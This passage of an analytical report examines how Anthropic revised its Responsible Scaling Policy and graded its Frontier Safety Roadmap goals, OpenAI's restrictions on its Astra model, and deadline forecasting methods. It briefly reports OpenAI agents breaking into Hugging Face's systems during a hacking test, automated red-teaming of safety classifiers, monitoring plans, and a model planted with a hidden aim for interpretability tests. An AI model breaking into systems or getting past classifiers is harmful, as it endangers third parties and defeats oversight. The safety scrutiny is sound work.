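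In March 2025, Anthropic dropped another promise about preparation. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models that needed the level below, so it should have had tests for ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic reasonably explained that thresholds don't fall into neat groups, but it dropped the promise only two months before it reached ASL-3 and would have had to keep it.

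The promise to pause always had exceptions. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version went much further, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

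### ASL-3 without proof of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards, which are for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic hadn't shown that its models could do this, but they passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low.

Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models helped people with biological work, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In February 2026, nine months after activating the safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity".

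The if-then commitment worked fairly well here. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024 and had the safeguards running seven months later. They included AI classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. They also limited how fast data could leave the company's network, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy for version 3.0, believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse without a policy of this kind. The work involved many teams with other priorities, and the public goal acted as a forcing function by giving them a shared reason to do it. He is less sure the work was the best use of everyone's effort.

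Anthropic also made the security standard easier to meet in the month it activated ASL-3. On 14 May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop, having previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users bypassing a model's restrictions, so a few employees capable of theft made little difference. That may be right, but the timing also fits a company narrowing a definition to meet a deadline.

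### Pressure to find that a threshold has not been crossed

ASL-3 was affordable, and this probably made it easier for Anthropic to be cautious. Suppose a lab thinks that a model has crossed a threshold with probability p. If the model has crossed it, leaving out the safeguards would cause harm H, and the safeguards cost C in either case. A lab that weighs these fairly will add the safeguards when

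p > C/H

Suppose a lab rates the harm of missing a crossed capability threshold (H) at 10 and the burden of the required safety measures (C) at 1. It will act on a 10% chance that its model has crossed the threshold. If the policy requires a long pause, so that C is 8, it will wait until the chance is 80%. A lab that believes the chance is 40% will therefore act in the first case and carry on in the second, with the same evidence.

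The lab might be making a sensible decision both times, but under its policy it can only find that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't. If the lab can't accept a pause, it must either report that the model is below the threshold or openly break its policy, and outsiders never learn about the 40% figure.

Karnofsky described something similar at Anthropic, writing of "distortive pressures" on the company's risk assessments and an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He also felt pressure to say that planned safeguards were on track to be strong enough. Declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged the company and, he thought, would have done the public little good.

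Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. His account isn't neutral evidence, because he was arguing for a change of policy and the pressure was one of his main reasons. But it reflects badly on his employer's earlier assessments, and Anthropic's published statements are consistent with it. On 10 February 2026, the company said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like".

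People at Anthropic generally understood the higher thresholds to require protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that development slowed about as much.

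This affected the work as well as the assessments. Karnofsky wrote that the ASL-4 goals seemed daunting and abstract, and that the urgency of the ASL-3 effort had gone. He explained that a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic had instead chosen its thresholds and safeguards based on what would make the risk low, without first checking whether it could deliver the safeguards in time.

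### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has repeatedly changed the definition of the threshold it found hard to rule out.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower threshold: AI that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Upper threshold: AI that dramatically speeds up effective scaling |
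| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with progress clearly meaning overall AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress that automation plausibly explains and that seems likely to lead to further acceleration |

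Version 3.0 removed the lower threshold two weeks after Anthropic said it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had crossed it. Crossing it would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risk of models pursuing aims of their own. Anthropic published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6 anyway, but it no longer had to decide whether later models had crossed the threshold.

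Under the July change, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI made research much faster but something else, such as a chip shortage, kept the overall pace the same. The reason is that progress might continue at that pace. This makes sense if the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it is less useful as a guide to security, because a thief who stole the model might have plenty of chips.

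The July version also let Anthropic count acceleration it expected but had not yet seen, which made the threshold easier to cross. Anthropic used this provision in November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, followed the change through the company's prospectus. In an earlier amendment, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment filed on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and tentatively concluded that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the assessment is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

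METR, an outside reviewer, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the November filing, agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. But even with unusual access to the company, METR couldn't determine clearly whether they had crossed the threshold.

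Anthropic declared the threshold crossed less than nine months after removing the promise to pause. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had previously used the version 3.0 threshold to measure the higher of the two older thresholds, so under the old policy the same finding would probably have meant a pause or the use of the escape clause. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once the consequences were less severe. But the company was also preparing to sell shares, and buyers could sue over material falsehoods in the prospectus, which gave it another strong reason to disclose.

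### The argument for dropping the pause

Anthropic defended version 3.0 by describing a collective-action problem. The danger from AI depends on what all developers do, so a step that would help if everyone took it could do harm if one company took it alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if a responsible company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

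Version 3.0 therefore separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would keep its ASL-3 protections and publish regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated safety goals. The stronger safeguards for more capable models became recommendations.

Anthropic still committed to delaying its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The policy requires no delay when several labs are close together and at least one is careless, which seems to be the situation Anthropic is most likely to face. By July, however, the policy said that Anthropic would "strongly consider"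 a delay in that situation.

The first premise, that risk depends on all developers, is true, but one company's pause can still reduce that risk. Suppose five labs each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one lab pauses and nothing else changes, the chance falls to about 7.8%. To cancel out this benefit, each of the other four labs' chances would have to rise to about 2.5%. That could happen if the paused lab's research or example had been keeping their risk down. Anthropic asserted that a pause would have this kind of effect but did not estimate its size.

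Anthropic's second premise was that rivals would not stop. Karnofsky thought that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that a lab which paused without compelling evidence of danger would look alarmist. This was reasonable in February 2026, when no frontier lab had publicly slowed down a model for long. The premise has since weakened. Anthropic itself called for an industry-wide pause in June, and Pachocki wrote in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. None of this binds any company to stop, but it suggests that political support for slowing down could change much faster than Anthropic assumed in its February policy.

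Third, Anthropic argued that a single company might be unable to implement the higher safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that judged SL5, RAND's top security standard, "currently not possible". But for automated research, version 3.0 recommends security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower, which Williams and Freund equate with the old policy's ASL-4 standard. RAND's judgement about SL5 doesn't show that SL4 was unachievable. The main evidence for that claim is Karnofsky's well-informed opinion, which outsiders can't check without seeing a schedule or a cost estimate.

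Williams and Freund were more concerned with Anthropic's realistic options. It could keep the promise and pause, falling behind its rivals. It could keep the promise and later use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option, although their first reaction to the new policy had been rather negative.

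They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. They also thought Anthropic could have made more commitments about things it fully controlled, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. The collective-action argument doesn't explain why Anthropic left these out, since neither would have put it far behind its rivals.

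### People who had relied on the promise

Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic was right to admit it wouldn't keep the promise, and thanked the company for saying so in advance. But he argued that it had broken promises people had relied on, making it harder for labs and governments to trust one another later. He also objected that the old escape clause applied when another developer reached a threshold first, whereas Anthropic was now willing to get there first.

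The policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise it, so the company could claim it had never promised to keep the pause forever. But its employees had often given a different impression. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said they had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic like a sailor tied to a mast. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic can't have read the policy. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move.

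Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, said Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider binding rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this but agreed the policy had played some role in recruitment. He wrote that the company's early text and many employees' statements, including some of his own, had made the commitments seem much more "ironclad" than they were, and that this showed poor judgement.

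Some people felt they had seen this before. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, recalled employees telling him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. After the company did push it, its supporters pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason to trust it. One of Mowshowitz's readers wrote that they no longer took any of Anthropic's corporate statements at face value.

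Habryka thought the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and supported abandoning it, but he wanted Anthropic to be accountable for having made a promise it couldn't keep. That seems right. Breaking a mistaken promise may be the best choice available, but the people who took jobs or softened their criticism because of the promise still have a complaint.

They also object to the timing. Thomas said that early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for the change the following month. Outsiders learned of it in February 2026. Plans under discussion may be dropped, and Anthropic did announce the change before it reached the thresholds in question. But for about a year, people outside the company were relying on a promise that some of those responsible for it wanted to withdraw.

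### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework classes a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that OpenAI concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development.

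OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing down a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI was already on alert because in July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI tightened security across its research. The release date below comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, and the other dates come from OpenAI's posts.

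| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down a service used in training, then restored it with restrictions |
| 7 August | Restricted Astra on preliminary evidence |
| 18 August | Said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
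| 3 September | Released Astra |

Like Anthropic in May 2025, OpenAI acted when it could show neither that its model was safe nor that it was dangerous. In OpenAI's case, the suspicion of danger proved correct. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser.

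OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, but the capability still arrived before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient 25 days after the first restrictions on Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the wider tightening of security, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covered.

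OpenAI delayed parts of one model's development for a few weeks and then released it. This burden was far smaller than what Anthropic had expected from its higher thresholds, where Karnofsky was considering a pause that might last years. The Astra case shows that a frontier lab will act on an uncertain warning when it can build the safeguards quickly, but it provides little evidence of what OpenAI would do if the safeguards took two years to build.

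Most of the computing power stayed in use. In the week after 7 August, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculated that the increase offset about 85% of the decline. These figures cover reinforcement learning, and their baseline is a period when earlier restrictions had already reduced that work.

They also reveal how much of the total was involved. If A is Astra's original allocation and B is everyone else's, then

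0.172B = 0.85 × 0.592A

so B is about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the processors in the analysis, and their share fell to about 11%. The total fell by only about 2%. If OpenAI wanted to keep one dangerous model in a secure environment, the 2% hardly matters. But a pause meant to give safety research time to catch up would have to reduce the total, because researchers can learn how to build the next model by training a different one.

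## Anthropic's published list of dated safety goals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and began publishing the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals. The list is a good test case for dates chosen to motivate people, because Anthropic stated that purpose at the start and has logged every change. Many of the goals need different departments to work together, and Anthropic (2026) hopes that publishing them will act as a "forcing function" for that cooperation.

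Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the company's dated safety goals as "ambitious but achievable" and "not hard commitments". Anthropic publicly grades its own progress. It may change a goal, but says it will try not to make one less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. It must also discuss changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The only stated penalty for falling short is reputational. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that it would "reflect poorly" on the company.

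In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and objected that it required people to trust Anthropic.

### Karnofsky's theory of forcing functions

Karnofsky thinks a public goal works mainly by settling arguments inside a company. Once everyone knows leaders support the goal, an employee whose decision would endanger it faces objections and may have to defend the decision to a superior. Missing the goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews. He believes most of the old policy's force came from this internal pressure, not from the threat of a pause.

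He compares the new goals to running 5 kilometres. He runs faster when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries to beat the world record, so a realistic goal with a mild penalty might achieve more than an impossible one with a severe penalty.

A goal must also still be worth achieving when its date arrives. While drafting the Roadmap, Anthropic asked whether the people needed for each goal thought it was doable, and what might later make the company wish it had worked on something else. Staff debated whether these goals would be as powerful as the old commitments. Karnofsky was fairly optimistic but said he couldn't be confident.

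Anthropic had no past completion times for most of this work, so it took the inside view and relied on the judgement of the people who would do it. It partly allowed for their likely optimism by saying how confident it was about several goals, in phrases such as "highly confident" and "moderate confidence". But because it gave no numerical probabilities, nobody can check whether its confidence was well calibrated.

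### Twelve goals

Anthropic set eight goals on 19 February 2026, two more on 2 April and two on 19 October. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of goals the company has completed or significantly changed.

| Goal | First date | Change and reason given | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Done by 2 April | Anthropic |
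| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | No follow-up goal, because other internal processes would drive the work | Done 29 March | Anthropic |
| Plan a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, to speed up other security work | "Broadly achieved" by 30 September | Anthropic |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | Published by 10 June, logged 8 July | Anthropic |
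| Build a prototype of "provable inference" | 30 September 2026 | Renamed, because the old term was too narrow | "Broadly achieved" by 30 September | Anthropic |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Update rule clarified in July; goal retired in October, to rethink alignment goals | Partly done | Anthropic |
| Publish a proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Open | – |
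| Outdo outsiders at finding ways past safeguards | 1 January 2027 | None | Done 6 October 2026 | Anthropic |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | – |
| Monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | – |
| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI | 15 January 2027 | None | Open | – |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added, because Anthropic is building more data centres | Open | – |

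The clearest success is in red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders for finding ways past its classifiers. It wanted to develop an internal method at least as good as all the participants together, but had only moderate confidence that it would succeed because this was a research problem. The automated system it built beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other, across eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic met the goal 87 days early.

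This grade is more convincing than the others because Anthropic had said in February how it would judge success. Still, beating the best entry on each question doesn't show that the system finds as wide a variety of attacks as hundreds of people do. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, but the comparison used only the biological weapons classifiers.

Anthropic was early with its policy proposals too. Three weeks before the target date, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that the proposals included government authority to block risky AI models.

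### Reasons for changing a goal

Anthropic postponed the secure research environment ten days before its deadline. The project explores what work would be like under extreme security, including isolated networks. The deadline applied to the first phase, which only involved listing the necessary components and making a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. The postponement extended the team's time from 43 days to 181. Anthropic said it would rather use the resources to speed up its broader security improvements, and that it had come to doubt whether isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

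By October, Anthropic had listed the controls it needed. It had also built prototype environments, which the first phase didn't require, to measure how much they would slow down work. It had largely set aside the full project's physical security "in favor of other work". "Broadly achieved" is therefore a fair grade for the first phase but would be too generous for the whole project. Anthropic also planned to run some of its systems in isolated environments soon, so it may have been too doubtful in May.

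The postponement shows how hard it would be to catch Anthropic breaking its rule against weakening goals it can't achieve. With enough staff, it could probably have finished a list of components by 15 May. A company can describe almost any delay as a change of priorities, because it could nearly always have moved people from other work. Outsiders can test such an explanation by looking at the work that gained the resources, which here was the goal of improving security across the company. That goal is still due on 1 July 2027, and in October Anthropic expanded it to include the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform. But the log doesn't record how many of the planned improvements are finished, so outsiders can't tell whether shifting the resources helped.

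Anthropic retired its alignment goal 18 days after it was due. The goal concerned Claude's Constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Anthropic had planned to assess its models' behaviour, thoroughly test its own arguments that they were well aligned, and check a sample of its training data against the Constitution. It carried out the assessments, using interpretability in all the recent ones, but tested its arguments less extensively than planned. It also checked the training data, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks turned up nothing that existing reviews had missed.

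Dropping a useless check is sensible, and fits Karnofsky's condition that a goal must still be worth achieving. But a check can find nothing either because the data is sound or because the check is weak, and this one looked for glaring inconsistencies that Claude could detect. Anthropic could find out which by planting bad examples in the data, as it had planted a hidden aim in a model to test its interpretability methods. Its explanation also doesn't cover the testing of its arguments, which fell short. Because the goal was already overdue, "partly missed" would be more accurate than "retired".

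Anthropic had already loosened this goal in July, in what it called a clarification. It originally promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. Now the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new version. If that takes four months, the public could wait seven months for the update instead of three. Anthropic has kept this promise as a standing plan, but of the Roadmap's four areas (security, alignment, safeguards against misuse, and policy), only alignment now has no dated goal.

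The data-retention goal concerned how long Anthropic keeps records of customers' use of its models. Keeping no records protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. After finishing its report, Anthropic said it was starting a major project on the subject without a public date, saying that another one wouldn't help push the work forward. That may be true inside the company, but a public date would also let outsiders see if the project is late.

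Anthropic changed its wording for provable inference when it announced success. Inference means running a model to produce output. Anthropic wanted to be able to prove that an output came from a particular set of weights, so that it would notice if an attacker had altered the model. In October it said it had "broadly achieved the second goal in full", although "broadly" and "in full" conflict. It had built a prototype that works on its production systems. It now calls the technique "inference verification", because it wants high assurance and thinks several methods could provide it. High assurance is a lower standard than proof, though the original goal only called for a prototype.

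### Counting the results

Seven of the twelve goals have closed. Anthropic labels six of them completed and one retired. Judged by the original dates, it met five, postponed one and retired one with part of the work undone. Its success rate is 86% if the postponed goal counts as a success and 71% if it doesn't. The five include starting the security projects, although Anthropic says only that it had done this by 2 April, a day after the target. It also loosened the wording of two of the seven goals, those on the Constitution and provable inference.

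Neither figure is much help in predicting whether Anthropic will meet its remaining goals. Even if every goal had the same, independent chance of success, five successes in seven would give a 95% confidence interval for that chance of about 29% to 96%. The goals also differed in what they required. Four needed only documents or decisions, and Anthropic met three of those on time. The other three required it to build or run something. It finished the red-teaming system early, completed the inference prototype under a looser name, and retired the alignment goal. The open goals include some of the most demanding, such as monitoring all critical AI development, so the results so far may overstate Anthropic's eventual success rate.

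Anthropic finished four of the goals within about three days of their current target dates. The dates may have influenced when the work was finished, or Anthropic may have chosen dates by which it already expected to finish. To show that the dates made a difference, Anthropic would need to compare these goals with similar work that had no public date.

No goal has come due since October. The next deadline is 15 December, for a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. The proposal must cover their funding, access and independence. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what these evaluators should see and no settled system for paying them.

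On 30 November, Amodei published principles for legislation on embedded evaluators and on the pace of AI development, which is the subject of the goal due in January. He called them an "early outline", so it would be generous to count them as a finished proposal on either topic. The January goal is very hard to fail, because Anthropic can also meet it by publishing an explanation of why it decided against a proposal.

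### Who checks the grades

Anthropic judged every result in the table itself, but its log makes this less of a problem. The log keeps the old wording, dates and stated confidence of goals that Anthropic has changed, so readers can recalculate its record using the original dates. It also records the correction of a typing error that had shown a 30 September deadline as 15 September. By contrast, when OpenAI narrowed its description of a research intern, outsiders had to reconstruct the changes from interviews.

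The log is still Anthropic's account of work that outsiders mostly can't see. Outsiders can read the policy proposals and the Constitution, but not the data-retention report or the list of security controls. Anthropic also removes some details from the public Roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers. All its full-time employees can read the complete version, so a false grade would be risky, but they are less likely to complain about one that is only generous.

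Anthropic's policy requires an outside review about once a year, but the review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had graded a goal but not check whether the grade was right. External reviewers of the Risk Reports could go further, since those reports must cover changed and missed goals, and these reviewers have been willing to criticise. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that a survey Anthropic had cited provided "little evidence about the level of overall risk", partly because of its sample size and framing.

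METR may soon be able to see more of the work behind the grades. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that Anthropic had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

### Research automation by early 2027

Anthropic published a forecast alongside the goals, calling it "plausible, as soon as early 2027", that its AI could take over all the work of big, leading research groups, or make that work go very much faster, in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. It expects to have accomplished most of its goals by then. Anthropic (2026) gave the same forecast in May and had not changed it by late November.

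Anthropic was right to plan around the earliest plausible date, but even that date may have been too late. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that people still had to give Claude the goal of an engineering task but no longer the method. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) said that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and that developers had to slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, though it was partly counting on future models. Its policy describes that threshold in almost the same words as the forecast.

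Anthropic had expected to mostly finish six listed pieces of work by that point. By its own account, on 10 November it had completed only three: the ambitious security projects, the red-teaming and the policy proposals. It had retired the alignment goal and was still working on automated attack investigations and on monitoring its AI development.

On 30 November, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause was not among the Roadmap's goals, and it suggests that meeting most of the dates had not been enough for safety work to keep pace with capabilities.

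A date that motivates people well can be a poor one to rely on for safety. Suppose Anthropic has a 70% chance of meeting each of its two remaining goals for 1 January, which would make them ambitious but achievable. If the chances are independent, it has only a 49% chance of meeting both. Anthropic writes that security depends on the weakest link, so missing one goal may leave an opening for an attacker. Yet it says that it hopes and expects to meet its targets "on time or ahead of schedule", and its policy lists several of them under the words "We will". Anthropic is therefore using the same dates to stretch its staff and to reassure the public.

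Mowshowitz's more basic objection was that the planned safeguards could reduce misuse and theft but did not address the central danger of automated research, that AI might improve itself too fast for anyone to control. Anthropic moved towards this view in October, when it added the policy goal on the pace of AI and wrote that speed itself could become an important risk.

The monitoring goal will be hard to grade when it comes due on 1 January because Anthropic words it in two ways. Anthropic titles it "Moving toward an 'eyes on everything' state", but says in its policy that it will "achieve" that state. Under the first wording, Anthropic could truthfully report that it had moved towards complete monitoring while large parts of its AI development remained unmonitored.

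## Ways to keep the estimate apart from the promise

Anthropic uses each date on its Roadmap both to push its staff and to tell the public what to expect. NASA instead sets one date for its project managers to work towards and a later one that Congress holds the agency to. An organisation that wants to copy this has to know how late its work might run, and it can start by looking at similar finished projects.

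### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. In *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, Flyvbjerg (2004) set out three steps in which British planners choose a class of similar finished projects, work out how far those projects overran, and decide where their own project belongs in that range. They then add a percentage to their estimate based on how much risk they will accept. For a road expected to cost £100 million, they would budget £115 million if they accepted a 50% risk of overspending, and £132 million if they accepted only 20%.

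The same method works for dates. The British Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) covers the schedules of 1,318 IT projects in its international data. The median project finished on time, but one in five took at least 58% longer than planned. Among the 36 British IT projects, the median overrun was 51%, and one in five overran by at least 140%.

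Suppose a lab expects a security upgrade to take 12 months, starting in January 2027.

| Class of past projects | Even chance of finishing by | 80% chance of finishing by |
|---|---|---|
| 1,318 international IT projects | December 2027 (12 months) | July 2028 (19 months) |
| 36 British IT projects | July 2028 (18 months) | May 2029 (29 months) |

Promising the upgrade for July 2028 is fairly safe based on the larger class, but the promise has only about an even chance of being kept based on the smaller one. Both classes meet the report's standard of 20 to 30 similar projects, so the planners have to judge which one their upgrade resembles more. Flyvbjerg warned that the last step, placing one's own project within the range, also depends on intuition and can reintroduce the optimism.

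Planners also have to choose how much risk of an overrun to accept. Flyvbjerg thought a 50% chance of staying within budget was acceptable for someone funding many projects, because savings on one can pay for overruns on another. For a standalone project, he recommended 80% to 90%. Most safety deadlines are like standalone projects, since finishing a policy paper early doesn't help if the safeguards for a new model are late.

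*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles on the method and finds its record generally positive but mixed. The method improved cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey, especially before the detailed design. It offered little in Iceland, where the road authority's estimates were already good, and a long study of a Danish megaproject found no improvement. It would have stopped some bad dams among 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, but also some worthwhile ones.

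Much of this evidence comes from applying the method to completed projects, which can't show how people behave once they know someone will adjust their figures. Cantarelli and colleagues cite researchers who warn that sponsors may submit lower estimates because they expect an increase later. The Department for Transport's report, which a consultancy wrote using a database that grew out of Flyvbjerg's, also credits the method with making wind farms more likely to finish on time and on budget. But one of the studies it cites reached that conclusion by assuming a bigger budget and a longer schedule, and a later deadline is easier to meet.

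Choosing a reference class is hardest for something nobody has built. Cantarelli and colleagues describe how other researchers recommended comparing fusion power plants with other kinds of projects that are similarly new and complex. A lab could do the same for an automated AI researcher, but the class would still leave out projects that never succeeded, and it might not account for the chance of an early result. The method therefore suits a security upgrade or a monitoring system much better than a research breakthrough.

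### NASA's two dates

NASA bases both of its dates on a joint confidence level, the probability that a project will finish within both its budget and its schedule. *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015), by the agency's inspector general, explains the calculation. The project team lists the remaining tasks and their costs, separating costs that grow with time, such as wages, from those that don't, such as materials. It includes specific risks, each with a probability and an effect, and uses optimistic, likely and pessimistic values to allow for other uncertainty. A computer then simulates the project thousands of times. If 7,000 of 10,000 simulations finish within a certain budget and by a certain date, that combination has a joint confidence level of 70%.

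A project is less likely to meet both its budget and its schedule than to meet either one. If it has an 80% chance of meeting each, and the two are independent, it has a 64% chance of meeting both. The actual figure is usually higher, because late projects also tend to go over budget.

NASA's *Funding Agency Baseline Commitment and Management Agreement Guidance* (2025) requires two agreements for every project costing more than $250 million. The project manager normally agrees to a budget and schedule with a confidence level of at least 50%. NASA then makes a commitment to Congress and the White House budget office, normally at 70%. Officials above the project hold the difference in reserve, so the manager can't simply spend it. This addresses Flyvbjerg's concern that a generous budget can weaken cost control if the project team thinks the extra money is available.

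NASA publishes the date it is more likely to meet and mostly keeps its more ambitious target internal. OpenAI and Anthropic instead publish ambitious targets without saying when they would be confident of finishing.

NASA's finance office also checks that the agency isn't relying on the same reserve money to protect two commitments. An AI lab could make a similar check before promising the same processors or security engineers to several projects.

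The early results looked good. NASA had historically given missions budgets that they had only about a 20% chance of meeting, and in the decade before the policy began in 2009, 85% of its large projects went over budget. NASA OIG found that five of the first ten projects to launch after a joint confidence analysis went over budget, only two of them by more than 10%.

But three of the ten had done the analysis only when NASA was revising their budgets. The Mars Science Laboratory, which carried the Curiosity rover, counts as 3% over budget because its final development cost of $1.77 billion is compared with its revised budget of $1.72 billion. That cost was 83% above the budget NASA had set in 2006. Some other teams had taken their existing estimate and chosen a confidence level to match it, which defeats the purpose of the calculation.

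A later comparison, Prince's *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy* (2019), found no benefit from using joint confidence levels. It compared 13 missions that had used them with 25 that hadn't. Development took 29% longer than planned in the first group and 28% longer in the second, and costs grew by about 28% in both. The groups were small and their results varied widely, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in the delays.

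Prince measured growth from each project team's estimate at the preliminary design stage, not from NASA's commitment to Congress. For 15 recent missions, costs grew by an average of 26% from the team's estimate but only 12% from the commitment. The two sets of figures don't count exactly the same costs, but they suggest that project teams remained about as optimistic under the policy, while the reserve made NASA's public promises more reliable. If so, AI labs could make more reliable promises without first having to rid their staff's estimates of the planning fallacy.

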